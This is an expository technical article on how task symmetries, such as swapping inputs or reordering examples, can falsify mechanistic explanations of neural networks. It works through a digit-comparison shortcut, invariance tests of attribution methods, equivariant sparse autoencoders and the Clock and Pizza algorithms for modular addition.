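# Using known task symmetries to falsify mechanistic explanations of model behavior

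## What a task symmetry is and how it can refute an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A mechanistic explanation consists of a proposed algorithm and a claim about which parts of the network carry out its steps. Such explanations can be wrong. A network that answers arithmetic questions correctly may be doing arithmetic, or it may be exploiting some regularity in the questions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle rules of thumb.

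A task symmetry is a change to the input whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance. For example, swapping the two people in "Is Ann taller than Bea?" reverses the correct answer, unless they are the same height, and reordering the items on a shopping list leaves the total the same. An explanation that spells out an algorithm implies what the network will do when the input changes in this way. In a symmetry test, a researcher runs the network on both inputs and checks whether its behavior changes as the explanation implies. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

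### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Most recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token, and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and usually an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks read from a shared channel, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input. The network then gives each candidate output a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Experimenters often track the difference between two logits, such as "yes" minus "no", because it shows how strongly the model favors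 one answer over the other, even when its answer does not change.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. If a probe can tell from the activations which of two numbers is larger, the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one input while setting a chosen internal part to the value it took on another, then measures how the output changes. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, identifies causal abstraction as the theory that formally describes them. If patching one head's activation from "Is 8 greater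 than 3?" into a run on "Is 3 greater than 8?" changes the answer from no to yes, that head carries something decisive about the comparison.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behavior. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behavior persists. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT* that the result depends on the kind of ablation, and that changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

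### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an input, g for a transformation, gx for the transformed input and f for the function from inputs to outputs. The function is invariant under g if

f(gx) = f(x)

for every x, and equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is a specified change of the output. Invariance is then the special case in which g′ does nothing, which is how Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, set out the definitions. The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that the transformations under study can reach from it.

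Swapping two entities gives invariance or equivariance depending on the relation between them. Swapping the names preserves the truth value of "Ann is married to Bea" but not of "Ann is Bea's mother." Permutations can also give either. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, study networks that classify a new point from a few labeled examples in the prompt. Reordering the examples doesn't change the correct answer, but swapping the labels 0 and 1 in all the examples swaps them in the answer too. Negation is an equivariance on statements that are plainly true or false. Negating "Paris is in France" produces a false statement, so g′ swaps true and false.

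A mechanistic explanation makes claims about the inside of the network as well, and these need an equation of their own. Let v(x) be some internal quantity. The explanation should supply a rule r(g) such that

v(gx) = r(g)v(x).

If a component holds the difference a − b between two numbers, swapping the numbers flips its sign, so r(g) is multiplication by −1. If the component holds the larger of the two, r(g) leaves it unchanged. A single measurement can therefore distinguish these two claims, even if the network answers correctly in both cases.

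In a real network, the researcher doesn't know r(g) in advance, and the obvious guess can be badly wrong. Schlesinger and colleagues give the example of the Sobel-X filter, which responds to changes in brightness from left to right. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and also flips the sign of every response. A test that assumes only the rotation would show a large error, even though the output changes according to an exact rule. One remedy is to fit r(g) from data. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a fitted transformation accounted for more than 97% of the variance in the transformed activations of three image models.

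If r(g) is fitted to the activations, the equation can hold trivially. When every input produces a different activation, v(x) identifies x, which determines gx and hence v(gx), so some rule, however complicated, always maps v(x) to v(gx). Schlesinger and colleagues encounter a practical form of this problem. Their information-based measure tests only whether the activations on original and transformed inputs determine each other. As the number of distinct outputs grows, it becomes less able to distinguish matched from mismatched pairs, because mismatched pairs also score highly. The equation is a meaningful test only when r(g) is simple or, better, when the explanation specifies r(g) before anyone measures the activations.

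### Origins in software testing

The idea of checking a system by comparing its outputs with one another predates its use on neural networks. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose answers are hard to verify. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. Checking that a route is the shortest may be impractical, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, and a program with a bug in its bookkeeping will often return two different lengths. Likewise, swapping two equations in a linear system must not change its solution.

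*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language processing with a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes to the input that should not affect the prediction, and its directional tests make changes that should move the prediction in a known direction. Neither needs labeled data. Replacing one person's name with another in tweets about airlines changed the predictions of three commercial sentiment classifiers in 2.4% to 15.1% of cases. These percentages are violation rates, the share of transformed pairs on which the required relation between the two outputs fails. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models, with an average violation rate of 18% and rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

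These tests don't identify the cause of a failure. In conventional software, a failing test leads the programmer to a line of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) observes that in a language model the root of the failure may lie somewhere among billions of parameters. A mechanistic explanation proposes a cause. Using a symmetry to test that explanation differs from using it to test the model, and a small example shows where the two differ.

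### Comparing two digits

A machine receives two distinct digits, a and b, and answers the question "is a greater than b?" Suppose that it ignores b and answers "yes" whenever a is at least 5, and "no" otherwise. The size of a is a shortcut feature, an input property that predicts the answer on the usual data but is not what the task depends on. "Yes" is correct for five values of b when a is 5, six when a is 6, and so on up to nine when a is 9, which makes 35 correct answers. Counting the correct "no" answers in the same way gives another 35. The machine is therefore right on 70 of the 90 ordered pairs, or 78%, and on a casual benchmark it might appear to have roughly learned the task.

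Swapping a and b should reverse the answer. The shortcut's answer reverses only when one digit is at least 5 and the other is below 5. If both are at least 5 (20 ordered pairs), the machine answers yes both ways round, and if both are below 5 (another 20), it answers no both ways round. It therefore violates the relation on 40 of the 90 ordered pairs, or 44%. These 40 form 20 couples, such as (7, 8) with (8, 7), and exactly one of the two identical answers in each couple must be wrong. These 20 errors are the only ones the shortcut makes, so the tester has detected them all without an answer key, but can't tell from the swap alone which answer in each couple is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note the same limit for label-free checks in general in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*.

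For any yes-or-no question that the swap reverses, the bookkeeping is simple:

error rate = ½ × violation rate + share of inputs answered wrongly both ways round.

The test cannot detect the last term, which happens to be zero for the shortcut. But a machine that always answers the wrong way round, saying yes exactly when a is less than b, passes the swap test on all 90 pairs with an accuracy of 0%, so the last term accounts for every pair. Milder cases are common in practice. In about 27% of the test groups in the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the required relation held although the answer to the original input was wrong.

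The choice of symmetry matters as well. Replacing each digit d by 9 − d also reverses the correct answer, so it is another symmetry of the task. The orbit of (7, 8) under both transformations is (7, 8), (8, 7), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Here is how five possible machines fare.

| Rule the machine follows | Correct answers (of 90) | Pairs violating the swap | Pairs violating d → 9 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
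| yes if a > b | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| yes if a ≥ 5 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| yes if b ≤ 4 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| always yes | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| yes if a < b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing d with 9 − d doesn't detect the shortcut at all, because it always moves a across the threshold and so reverses the shortcut's answer along with the correct one. The table also includes two different shortcuts with the same accuracy and the same 40 violations, but given 7 and 8, the rule about a answers yes in both orders, while the rule about b answers no in both. A violation rate is therefore a poor way to identify a mechanism, since most of the information is in which pairs fail and what the model answers on them.

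Real models can fail in a similar way. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. Two older, small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named the second number regardless of the values, and their accuracy was about 50%. Such models fail the swap test on nearly every pair, because changing the order of the numbers changes which one they name. Yet linear probes on their activations identified the larger number with 98% accuracy for Llama and 96% for Mistral. From the probe results alone, someone might conclude that the network works out the comparison and then reports it. The models' answers are enough to refute the second part of that explanation. The two measurements are not perfectly comparable, because only the prompt for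 the answers included a worked example, but that example would need to have a large effect to rescue the explanation.

### Task, model and explanation

A task symmetry is a fact about correct answers. It specifies a transformation and the change a correct answerer would show under it. We have to test whether a model respects the symmetry, and work through an explanation to find out whether it implies the symmetry. The task, the model and the explanation can all differ. Because an explanation is a claim about the model, only a mismatch with the model can refute it. The model's errors on the task do not by themselves count against the explanation. For example, "Yes if a is at least 5" perfectly explains the shortcut machine, including its 20 errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) allow for this case in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* when they note that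 some models may run on "bags of faulty heuristics". Conversely, if a model's predictions are invariant, a faithful explanation has to reflect that, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*.

Setting the explanation's prediction beside the model's behavior gives four possible outcomes.

When the explanation implies a symmetry and the model has it, the explanation gains some support, but usually very little, because most rival explanations would pass the same test. Every algorithm that solves a task has the task's symmetries. A machine could subtract b from a and check the sign, look the pair up in a stored table of 90 answers, or count upward from b until it meets a. Swapping a and b reverses the answer in all three cases, and it also reverses the answer of a machine that is always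 wrong. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) similarly cautions that a program without violations may still contain faults.

When the model breaks a symmetry that the explanation implies it keeps, the explanation is false for the inputs concerned. For example, the claim that the shortcut machine compares a with b fails on 7 and 8, but the machine's answers to 2 and 8 are consistent with it. A defender can legitimately narrow the claim or add a missing piece, such as a bias toward yes, if the new version makes predictions of its own. Internal measurements help to locate the error. If a component holds a − b, and the sign of that value flips under the swap while the answer stays the same, then the claim about that component stands and the error lies between the component and the output.

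The reverse mismatch is easier to overlook because it can occur when the model makes no errors. Suppose a researcher proposes the rule "yes if a is at least 5" for a machine that in fact compares the digits correctly. The rule agrees with the machine on 70 of the 90 pairs, but it gives the same answer to (7, 8) and (8, 7), while the machine gives opposite answers. The explanation is refuted because it implies that the machine breaks a symmetry the machine actually keeps.

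A success is most informative when the model and the explanation break the symmetry in the same specific way. The swap joins the 90 pairs into 45 couples, each of which can pass or fail, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of failure, and the threshold rule predicts one of them. That number exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the patterns are not equally likely and the rule about b predicts the same one. Still, few rival accounts would predict that 7 and 8 fail while 2 and 8 pass. Finding only that the model and the explanation both fail sometimes would be much weaker evidence. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this standard by testing ten models on questions such as which of two rivers is longer, with each pair presented in both orders. For the smallest models, a simple statistical predictor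 based only on the order of mention, the fame of the entities and word associations predicted the choices better than the models' own figures for the lengths did. That is good evidence for a shortcut, though it does not show where in the network the shortcut is.

### What every test assumes

A refutation is sound only if the transformation affects the correct answer exactly as the tester believes, which is hard to guarantee in ordinary language. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was a transformation that altered the text too much or too little, such as a paraphrase that shifted the meaning. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. The relation with the 80% violation rate swaps two entities in an asymmetric relation and expects the opposite relation back. But a pair of entities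 can stand in more than one relation (David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity"), so two correct answers may fail to correspond.

The new input must also not be unusual in some other way. Replacing a common name with a rare one preserves the logic of a question, but the rare name may split into more tokens and may hardly occur in the training data, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the algorithm being tested. Swapping two rare names with each other is a safer test because both versions of the question are equally unusual.

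Chess illustrates how hard it can be to separate such causes. Fluri and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level and rates positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling rights cannot change its value, but Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions. Swapping the roles of White and Black should not matter either, and there the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from a database of games. This comparison does not establish that the engine learned one symmetry better than the other, because the pawnless positions were artificial and of a kind that is rare in master play, and their figure records the largest difference over several transformations of each board. The rate also depends on the threshold, and raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 reduces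 the 20.2% to 0.6%. If a model samples its answers at random, some violations will appear even between two runs on the same input, so the violation rate between identical runs is the natural baseline.

The last assumption is that the explanation is precise enough to predict something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. They want explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a working program. Many published explanations fall short. Lee and colleagues complain of internal features that affect several behaviors at once, interventions that work on one input and fail on a similar one, and distinct features that all seem to drive the same behavior. The claim "This head matters for comparing digits" may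 be true, and an ablation may confirm it, but it is compatible with any result of the swap test. The claim "This head writes a − b, and the output depends only on its sign" implies that the swap flips the sign in the head and reverses the answer on all 90 pairs, so one clear exception shows that the claim is false as stated.

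## Explanations of networks that are symmetric by construction

A symmetry test refutes an explanation that breaks a symmetry the model has. Normally the tester has to measure whether the model has the symmetry, and testing only a sample of inputs leaves room for doubt, but some networks are designed in a way that guarantees it. For example, a bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs in a text and computes its output from those counts alone, so reordering the words can't change the output. If an explanation of how it classified a film review attributes the classification to different words after the review is shuffled, the explanation is wrong.

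Crabbé and van der Schaar used this argument to test explanation methods. The methods they tested are less ambitious than mechanistic explanations because they don't yield a proposed algorithm, but they do yield claims about what a prediction depends on, and those claims can contradict a guaranteed symmetry.

### Two scores for three kinds of explanation

Feature importance explains a network's prediction by assigning a number to each part of the input, such as each pixel. If the image moves ten pixels to the right, the important pixels should move with it, so feature importance should be equivariant. Example importance assigns a number to each training example according to its influence on the prediction. Moving the image doesn't change the training set, so these numbers should be invariant. Concept-based explanations record whether a classifier can detect human-chosen concepts, such as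 "shoe", in the network's activations. They should also be invariant, because moving a shoe doesn't change which concepts the image contains.

The transformations must form a group, which means that the set contains the transformation that does nothing, that each one can be undone, and that combining two of them gives another in the set. The scores for a group G with |G| members are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

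Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g′e(x)],

where the sum runs over every g in G, and g′ is the change that g should cause in the explanation. For lists of numbers, s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. For yes-or-no concepts, s is the share of matching entries. A score of 1 means that the explanation respects the symmetry perfectly on that input. Some groups are far too large to sum over (a cloud of 1,000 points has more than 10³² reorderings), and there Crabbé and van der Schaar drew 50 transformations at random.

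Concept-based explanations should be invariant only when the symmetry preserves the concept. For example, after a horizontal reflection, an image of a shoe still shows a shoe, but a shoe pointing left now points right.

### Which methods failed

The experiments covered these networks:

| Data | Symmetry | Source of the symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | shifts in time, wrapping around | circular convolutions, then an average over time |
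| Molecules as graphs | renumbering the atoms | sum over atoms |
| 3D objects as point clouds | reordering the points | maximum over points |
| Film reviews | reordering the words | word counts |
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | horizontal and vertical shifts | circular convolutions, then an average over positions |
| Photographs (CIFAR100, STL10) | rotations and reflections | design favors the symmetry without guaranteeing it |

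Among the feature-importance methods, Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation failed. Both compare the input with a randomly chosen baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of a feature. This can break the symmetry even for a network that just adds two numbers, f(a, b) = a + b. With the baseline (0, 0), the input (3, 2) gets importances 3 and 2, and the swapped input (2, 3) gets 2 and 3, as it should. With the baseline (1, 0), the input (3, 2) gets 2 and 2, but (2, 3) gets 1 and 3. The number 3 then has importance 2 in the first position and 3 in the second, although the network treats the positions alike.

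The general proof is similar. If f(gx) = f(x) for every x, and g only permutes the entries of the input, then the gradient at gx is the gradient at x with its entries permuted in the same way. The widely used Integrated Gradients method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the result by the input minus the baseline. The symmetry maps the line for x onto the line for gx only if it leaves the baseline unchanged. Every symmetry in the table leaves an all-zero baseline unchanged.

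Crabbé and van der Schaar chose five clothing images to illustrate how Gradient SHAP fails. Shifting each image hardly changed the network's prediction, but the attribution map for the shifted image had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.21 with the original map shifted by the same amount. Because the images were chosen to show failure, these values don't indicate the average similarity. Some of the discrepancy may also be noise, because Gradient SHAP uses random baselines and can give two different maps for the same image.

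Whether example-importance methods were invariant depended on what they compute. Influence Functions and TracIn, which use the network's loss (a measure of its error), were consistently invariant. They measure how the loss changes with the network's parameters, so the symmetry must also hold at nearby parameter settings, which a symmetric architecture guarantees but training alone would not. Methods that compare activations were invariant only on layers whose activations are themselves invariant, as were both concept-based methods. A lack of invariance on other layers does not as clearly mean that the method is wrong. In a layer before the averaging step, the activations for a shifted image differ from those for the original, so a method that reports a difference may describe that layer correctly. The mistake is to treat that description as an explanation of the prediction.

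Crabbé and van der Schaar report average scores for the networks trained on STL10, which they also ran on a different collection of photographs. Integrated Gradients scored 0.87 for equivariance, a third method called DeepLift scored 0.85, and Gradient SHAP scored 0.81. For invariance, the two loss-based methods scored 0.99, while a method that compares activations scored 0.98 on a late layer and 0.64 on an early one. The scale is lenient because the average includes the transformation that does nothing, which scores 1 for any method without randomness. In the addition example with the baseline (1, 0), the swap has a cosine similarity of 0.89, so a plainly inconsistent explanation still scores 0.95.

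### When the network is only nearly symmetric

The STL10 networks are only approximately invariant, so the shortfall in their scores can't all be attributed to the explanation methods. During training, such a network's predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients became much less equivariant. This is possible because a function's slope can change much more than its value. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000a) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. A map built from gradients then fails the test because it represents the slopes correctly. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore warn against assuming that a method that passes on an invariant network will also pass on a nearly invariant one.

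In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) pass a prediction's score backward through an image transformer, dividing it among the inputs at each step. They prove that the resulting map is equivariant if every layer of the network is equivariant and the output is invariant. Swin, a widely used image transformer, doesn't meet this condition because it processes images in windows fixed to the frame. When they shifted images by whole windows, Swin's internal computation drifted by about 0.07, and the maps before and after the shift had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. They conclude that their maps track the model. The 0.90 correlation is weak evidence for this, since a map that ignored the model could be even more consistent. The drop in consistency as the drift grew is better evidence.

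### Averaging an explanation over the group

For methods that fail, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose a repair, which is to explain every transformed version of the input and average the results:

e_avg(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx).

The average is invariant for any e. Replacing x by hx, with h in the group, changes each term from e(gx) to e(ghx). As g runs through the group, so does gh, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. For feature importance, where the goal is equivariance, each map must be transformed back by g⁻¹ before averaging, so the terms become g⁻¹e(gx). In tests on heartbeats and clothing images, the invariance of concept-based explanations rose steadily with the number of transformations in the average and became perfect when the average covered the whole group.

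The proof doesn't use the network, so the repaired score contains no information about whether the explanation is true. If an explanation of the adding network attributes the whole sum to the first number, the inputs (3, 2) and (2, 3) both get importances 5 and 0. The swap should have changed these to 0 and 5, so the cosine similarity is 0 and the explanation fails the test. After averaging, both inputs get importances 2.5 and 2.5. The equivariance score is now 1, but the explanation is still false, because the numbers in (3, 2) contributed 3 and 2. An explanation that gives every pixel the same importance in every image would also score 1, even without averaging.

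Averaging can still be useful because a true explanation of a symmetric network is already symmetric, so averaging leaves it unchanged and shrinks only the error. In the example, the squared error of the importances, averaged over the two inputs, falls from 13 to 0.5. When the symmetries only move entries around, averaging can never increase this error. Someone who wants the best available map should therefore consider averaging, but should run the symmetry test first, since averaging destroys the evidence that the test relies on. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that are symmetric by design, and they interpret the average as a single explanation for the whole orbit. For a concept classifier, the average is the fraction of the orbit on which the classifier detects the concept.

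Newer methods routinely use averaging. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) averages maps over small random rotations and other perturbations to remove the grid patterns that image transformers leave in them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) similarly averages over 50 random rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts and flips, and offers this as optional smoothing "without an exactness claim". That caution is correct because two 10-degree rotations make a 20-degree rotation, which is outside the set, so the reordering proof fails.

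Such maps need a test that they don't pass automatically because of the averaging. Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels starting with those rated least important and checked how well the prediction held up. Their maps did better than the alternatives. They also measured how often the highest-rated point fell on the right object. On one model their method scored 65.8%, against 53.8% for the best competitor, though on another the margin was under two percentage points. However, scores based on location can be misleading. Nishankar and colleagues found that on photographs with large, centered objects, a blob fixed in the middle of the frame, regardless of the image, scored nearly perfectly on a similar pointing test.

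Some researchers also train the network until its explanation maps for an image and for the flipped image match. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that if the maps don't reflect what drives the prediction, the network can learn to produce matching maps while remaining sensitive to the flip.

### Building the symmetry into a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of features, of which only a few are active on any one input:

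v(x) ≈ z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on x. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognize, but training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, and quite different sets of directions can meet that criterion equally well.

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* argues that symmetric data make this worse. Unless the network is invariant, rotating an image by 90 degrees changes the network's activations. The autoencoder can represent a rotated hook as the same feature or as a different one, and the reconstruction error does not favor the first. Eight shapes in four orientations might take up 32 directions. An autoencoder with too few features tends to learn blends that match no real shape, and one with many learns overlapping directions.

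The remedy is to assume that a transformation leaves the strengths alone and changes all the directions by one linear rule:

v(gx) = r(g)v(x) ≈ z₁(x)r(g)d₁ + z₂(x)r(g)d₂ + …

Training has two independent parts. The autoencoder learns to produce the same strengths for every image in an orbit and to reconstruct the activations of one standard member. A matrix M learns to map an image's activations to those of the same image after a quarter turn, so M² describes a half turn. Reflections need a second matrix. The benefit of M depends on the network. In a small convolutional network, M accounts for 99% of the variance in the transformed activations, compared with 18% under the assumption that rotation leaves the activations unchanged. In a large pretrained image transformer, the figures are 98% and 95%.

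To test whether the features are useful, the experimenters trained probes on the autoencoders' output. One data set contained images of four simple shapes, one in each quadrant. The table gives the probes' F1 scores for one setting with rotations and reflections. An F1 score combines misses and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. The wide autoencoder has four times as many features as the others.

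| Question for the probe | Ordinary | Ordinary, wide | Best equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the shape present? | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Across all settings, the best of the three equivariant variants beat every ordinary autoencoder in 79 of 80 such comparisons. The very large advantage on orientation is suspect, though, because the equivariant autoencoder learns to discard the rotation, and restoring it requires applying the right power of M to the output. Choosing that power requires knowing how far the image was turned, which nearly determines the shapes' orientation, since they turn with the whole image. The first row is a fairer comparison, and the gain there is modest.

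Two sets of real images avoid the problem, because their labels don't depend on orientation and the probes read only the strengths. One contains 10,000 galaxies in four classes, and the other contains 41,906 blood cells of 18 types. The equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate probes on both sets, and on the galaxies these probes matched ones trained on the network's full activations. But the equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed the activations less accurately than ordinary autoencoders. Of the three equivariant variants tested on the galaxies, the one that reconstructed the activations most accurately gave the least accurate probes.

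This is good evidence against the common practice of ranking autoencoders by reconstruction error alone. It doesn't show that poor reconstruction is desirable, since the equivariant versions tended to do better on both measures for two small networks trained on the shapes. Some of the reconstruction loss elsewhere comes from the method itself. M misses 5% to 6% of the variance on the galaxies and 11% to 12% on the blood cells, so even a perfect reconstruction of the standard image would contain errors after M turned it.

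As with averaging, the invariance of the strengths can't count as a discovery about the network, because training imposed it. The claim that a single linear rule, M, describes how a rotation changes the activations of every image could still be false. M fits the blood cells less well, which suggests that the claim is only roughly true for them.

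## Modular addition: telling two algorithms apart

The explanations that researchers have proposed for modular addition are complete algorithms with a formula for every logit, unlike attribution maps and autoencoder features. A tester can therefore work out exactly what each algorithm implies about a transformed input. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. For 51 and 22, the sum is 73 and the answer is 14, as on a clock with 59 hours. There are 3,481 ordered pairs and 59 possible answers.

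In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on 80% of the pairs and kept those that answered all the remaining pairs correctly. They compared two in detail. Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer. Model A was the same except that its attention always gave both numbers equal weight, so its attention heads could only add up what they received from the two positions. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered a network like Model B and found that it used an algorithm Zhong and colleagues call Clock. It was natural to expect Model A to use Clock too.

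### Two algorithms on one circle

A network starts by replacing each number with a learned list of numbers, its embedding. In both models the trained embeddings formed circles, with a at the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and k is a whole number. With k = 1 the numbers sit in order around the circle. With k = 17, each step from one number to the next covers 17/59 of a turn. A network usually has several circles with different values of k, runs the algorithm on each of them and adds up the logits.

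Clock adds the angles wa and wb by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to a + b. Going past a full turn does no harm, because 73 steps and 14 steps lead to the same point. The network then scores each candidate answer c by how closely its own point lines up with this one:

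Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Multiplying two inputs is awkward for an MLP block, which multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights and then applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Attention can multiply, because it weights the information it moves by scores that themselves depend on the input, but Model A's attention has no such scores. Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A runs a different algorithm, Pizza, which starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings:

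½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

For a given answer, all these midpoints lie on one line through the center, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle w(a + b)/2 and ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both. For a point (r cos t, r sin t), where r may be negative,

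|r cos t| − |r sin t| ≈ |r| cos 2t,

with an error of at most 0.17|r|. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives |r| sin 2t. A network with ReLUs can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Here t is w(a + b)/2 and r is cos(w(a − b)/2), so comparing the result with each candidate c gives

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is never zero, because 59 is odd, so Pizza also ranks the correct answer first.

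### Choosing a transformation

Swapping a and b, the most obvious symmetry, cannot separate the two algorithms. The swap leaves a + b unchanged and reverses the sign of a − b, which does not change its cosine, so all 59 logits stay the same under either algorithm.

A more useful transformation adds t to a and subtracts t from b. The correct answer stays the same, and the orbit of a pair consists of the 59 pairs with the same sum. For example, (7, 7), (12, 2) and (51, 22) all have the answer 14. Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 on every pair in the orbit. Under Pizza, with k = 1, that logit depends on the difference a − b:

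| Pair | Difference | Clock's correct logit | Pizza's correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (12, 2) | 10 | 1 | 0.86 |
| (51, 22) | 29 | 1 | 0.03 |

Both algorithms still answer 14 every time, so the violation rate for answers is zero and only the logits distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues use this contrast in a score called distance irrelevance. For each difference, they take the standard deviation of the correct logit over the 59 pairs with that difference. They then divide the average of these values by the standard deviation over all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores 0, because its correct logit depends only on the difference. A score near 1 means that the difference explains almost none of the variation in the correct logit. An ideal Clock has no score, because its correct logit never varies and the formula gives 0/0. A real Clock network gets a score only because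 it is imperfect, and a high score means that its imperfections depend little on the difference. Zhong and colleagues found scores of 0 to 0.4 typical of Pizza and 0.4 to 1 typical of Clock.

Their other score, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to E_a and E_b, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. Each gradient lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of that embedding changes. Pizza uses only the sum E_a + E_b, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect. The two gradients are therefore identical, and the score should be about 1. For Clock, differentiating the product formula gives a gradient with respect to E_a that points at the angle w(c − b) and a gradient with respect to E_b that points at w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages exactly 0 over all pairs, so the score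 should be about 0 for an ideal Clock.

A commutative network can still score low. Commutativity implies only that the gradient with respect to E_a on the input (a, b) equals the gradient with respect to E_b on (b, a), whereas the score compares both gradients on the same input. The score tests the explanation's claim about how the network combines its inputs. It does not test a task symmetry in the strict sense, because a slightly altered embedding no longer represents any number and so has no correct answer. Clock's logits stay the same when an amount is subtracted from one number and added to the other, and Pizza's stay the same when a vector is subtracted from one embedding and added to the other.

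### What the two models did

Zhong and colleagues also checked the formulas directly on Model A. They kept one circle of its embeddings at a time, removed the rest, and compared all 205,379 resulting logits with each formula.

| Measurement | Ideal Clock | Ideal Pizza | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0% | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | undefined | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
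| Variance the Clock formula explains | 100% | 81% | 75.4–75.6% | – |
| Variance the Pizza formula explains | 81% | 100% | 99.2–99.3% | – |

Model A is therefore the Pizza network, although one sentence of the paper reverses the labels.

The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so each explains 8/π² of the variance in the other, or about 81%, as shown in the table. The Clock formula's 75% on Model A is therefore close to what a pure Pizza network would produce. A researcher who fitted only the Clock formula might have taken that 75% for a rough confirmation.

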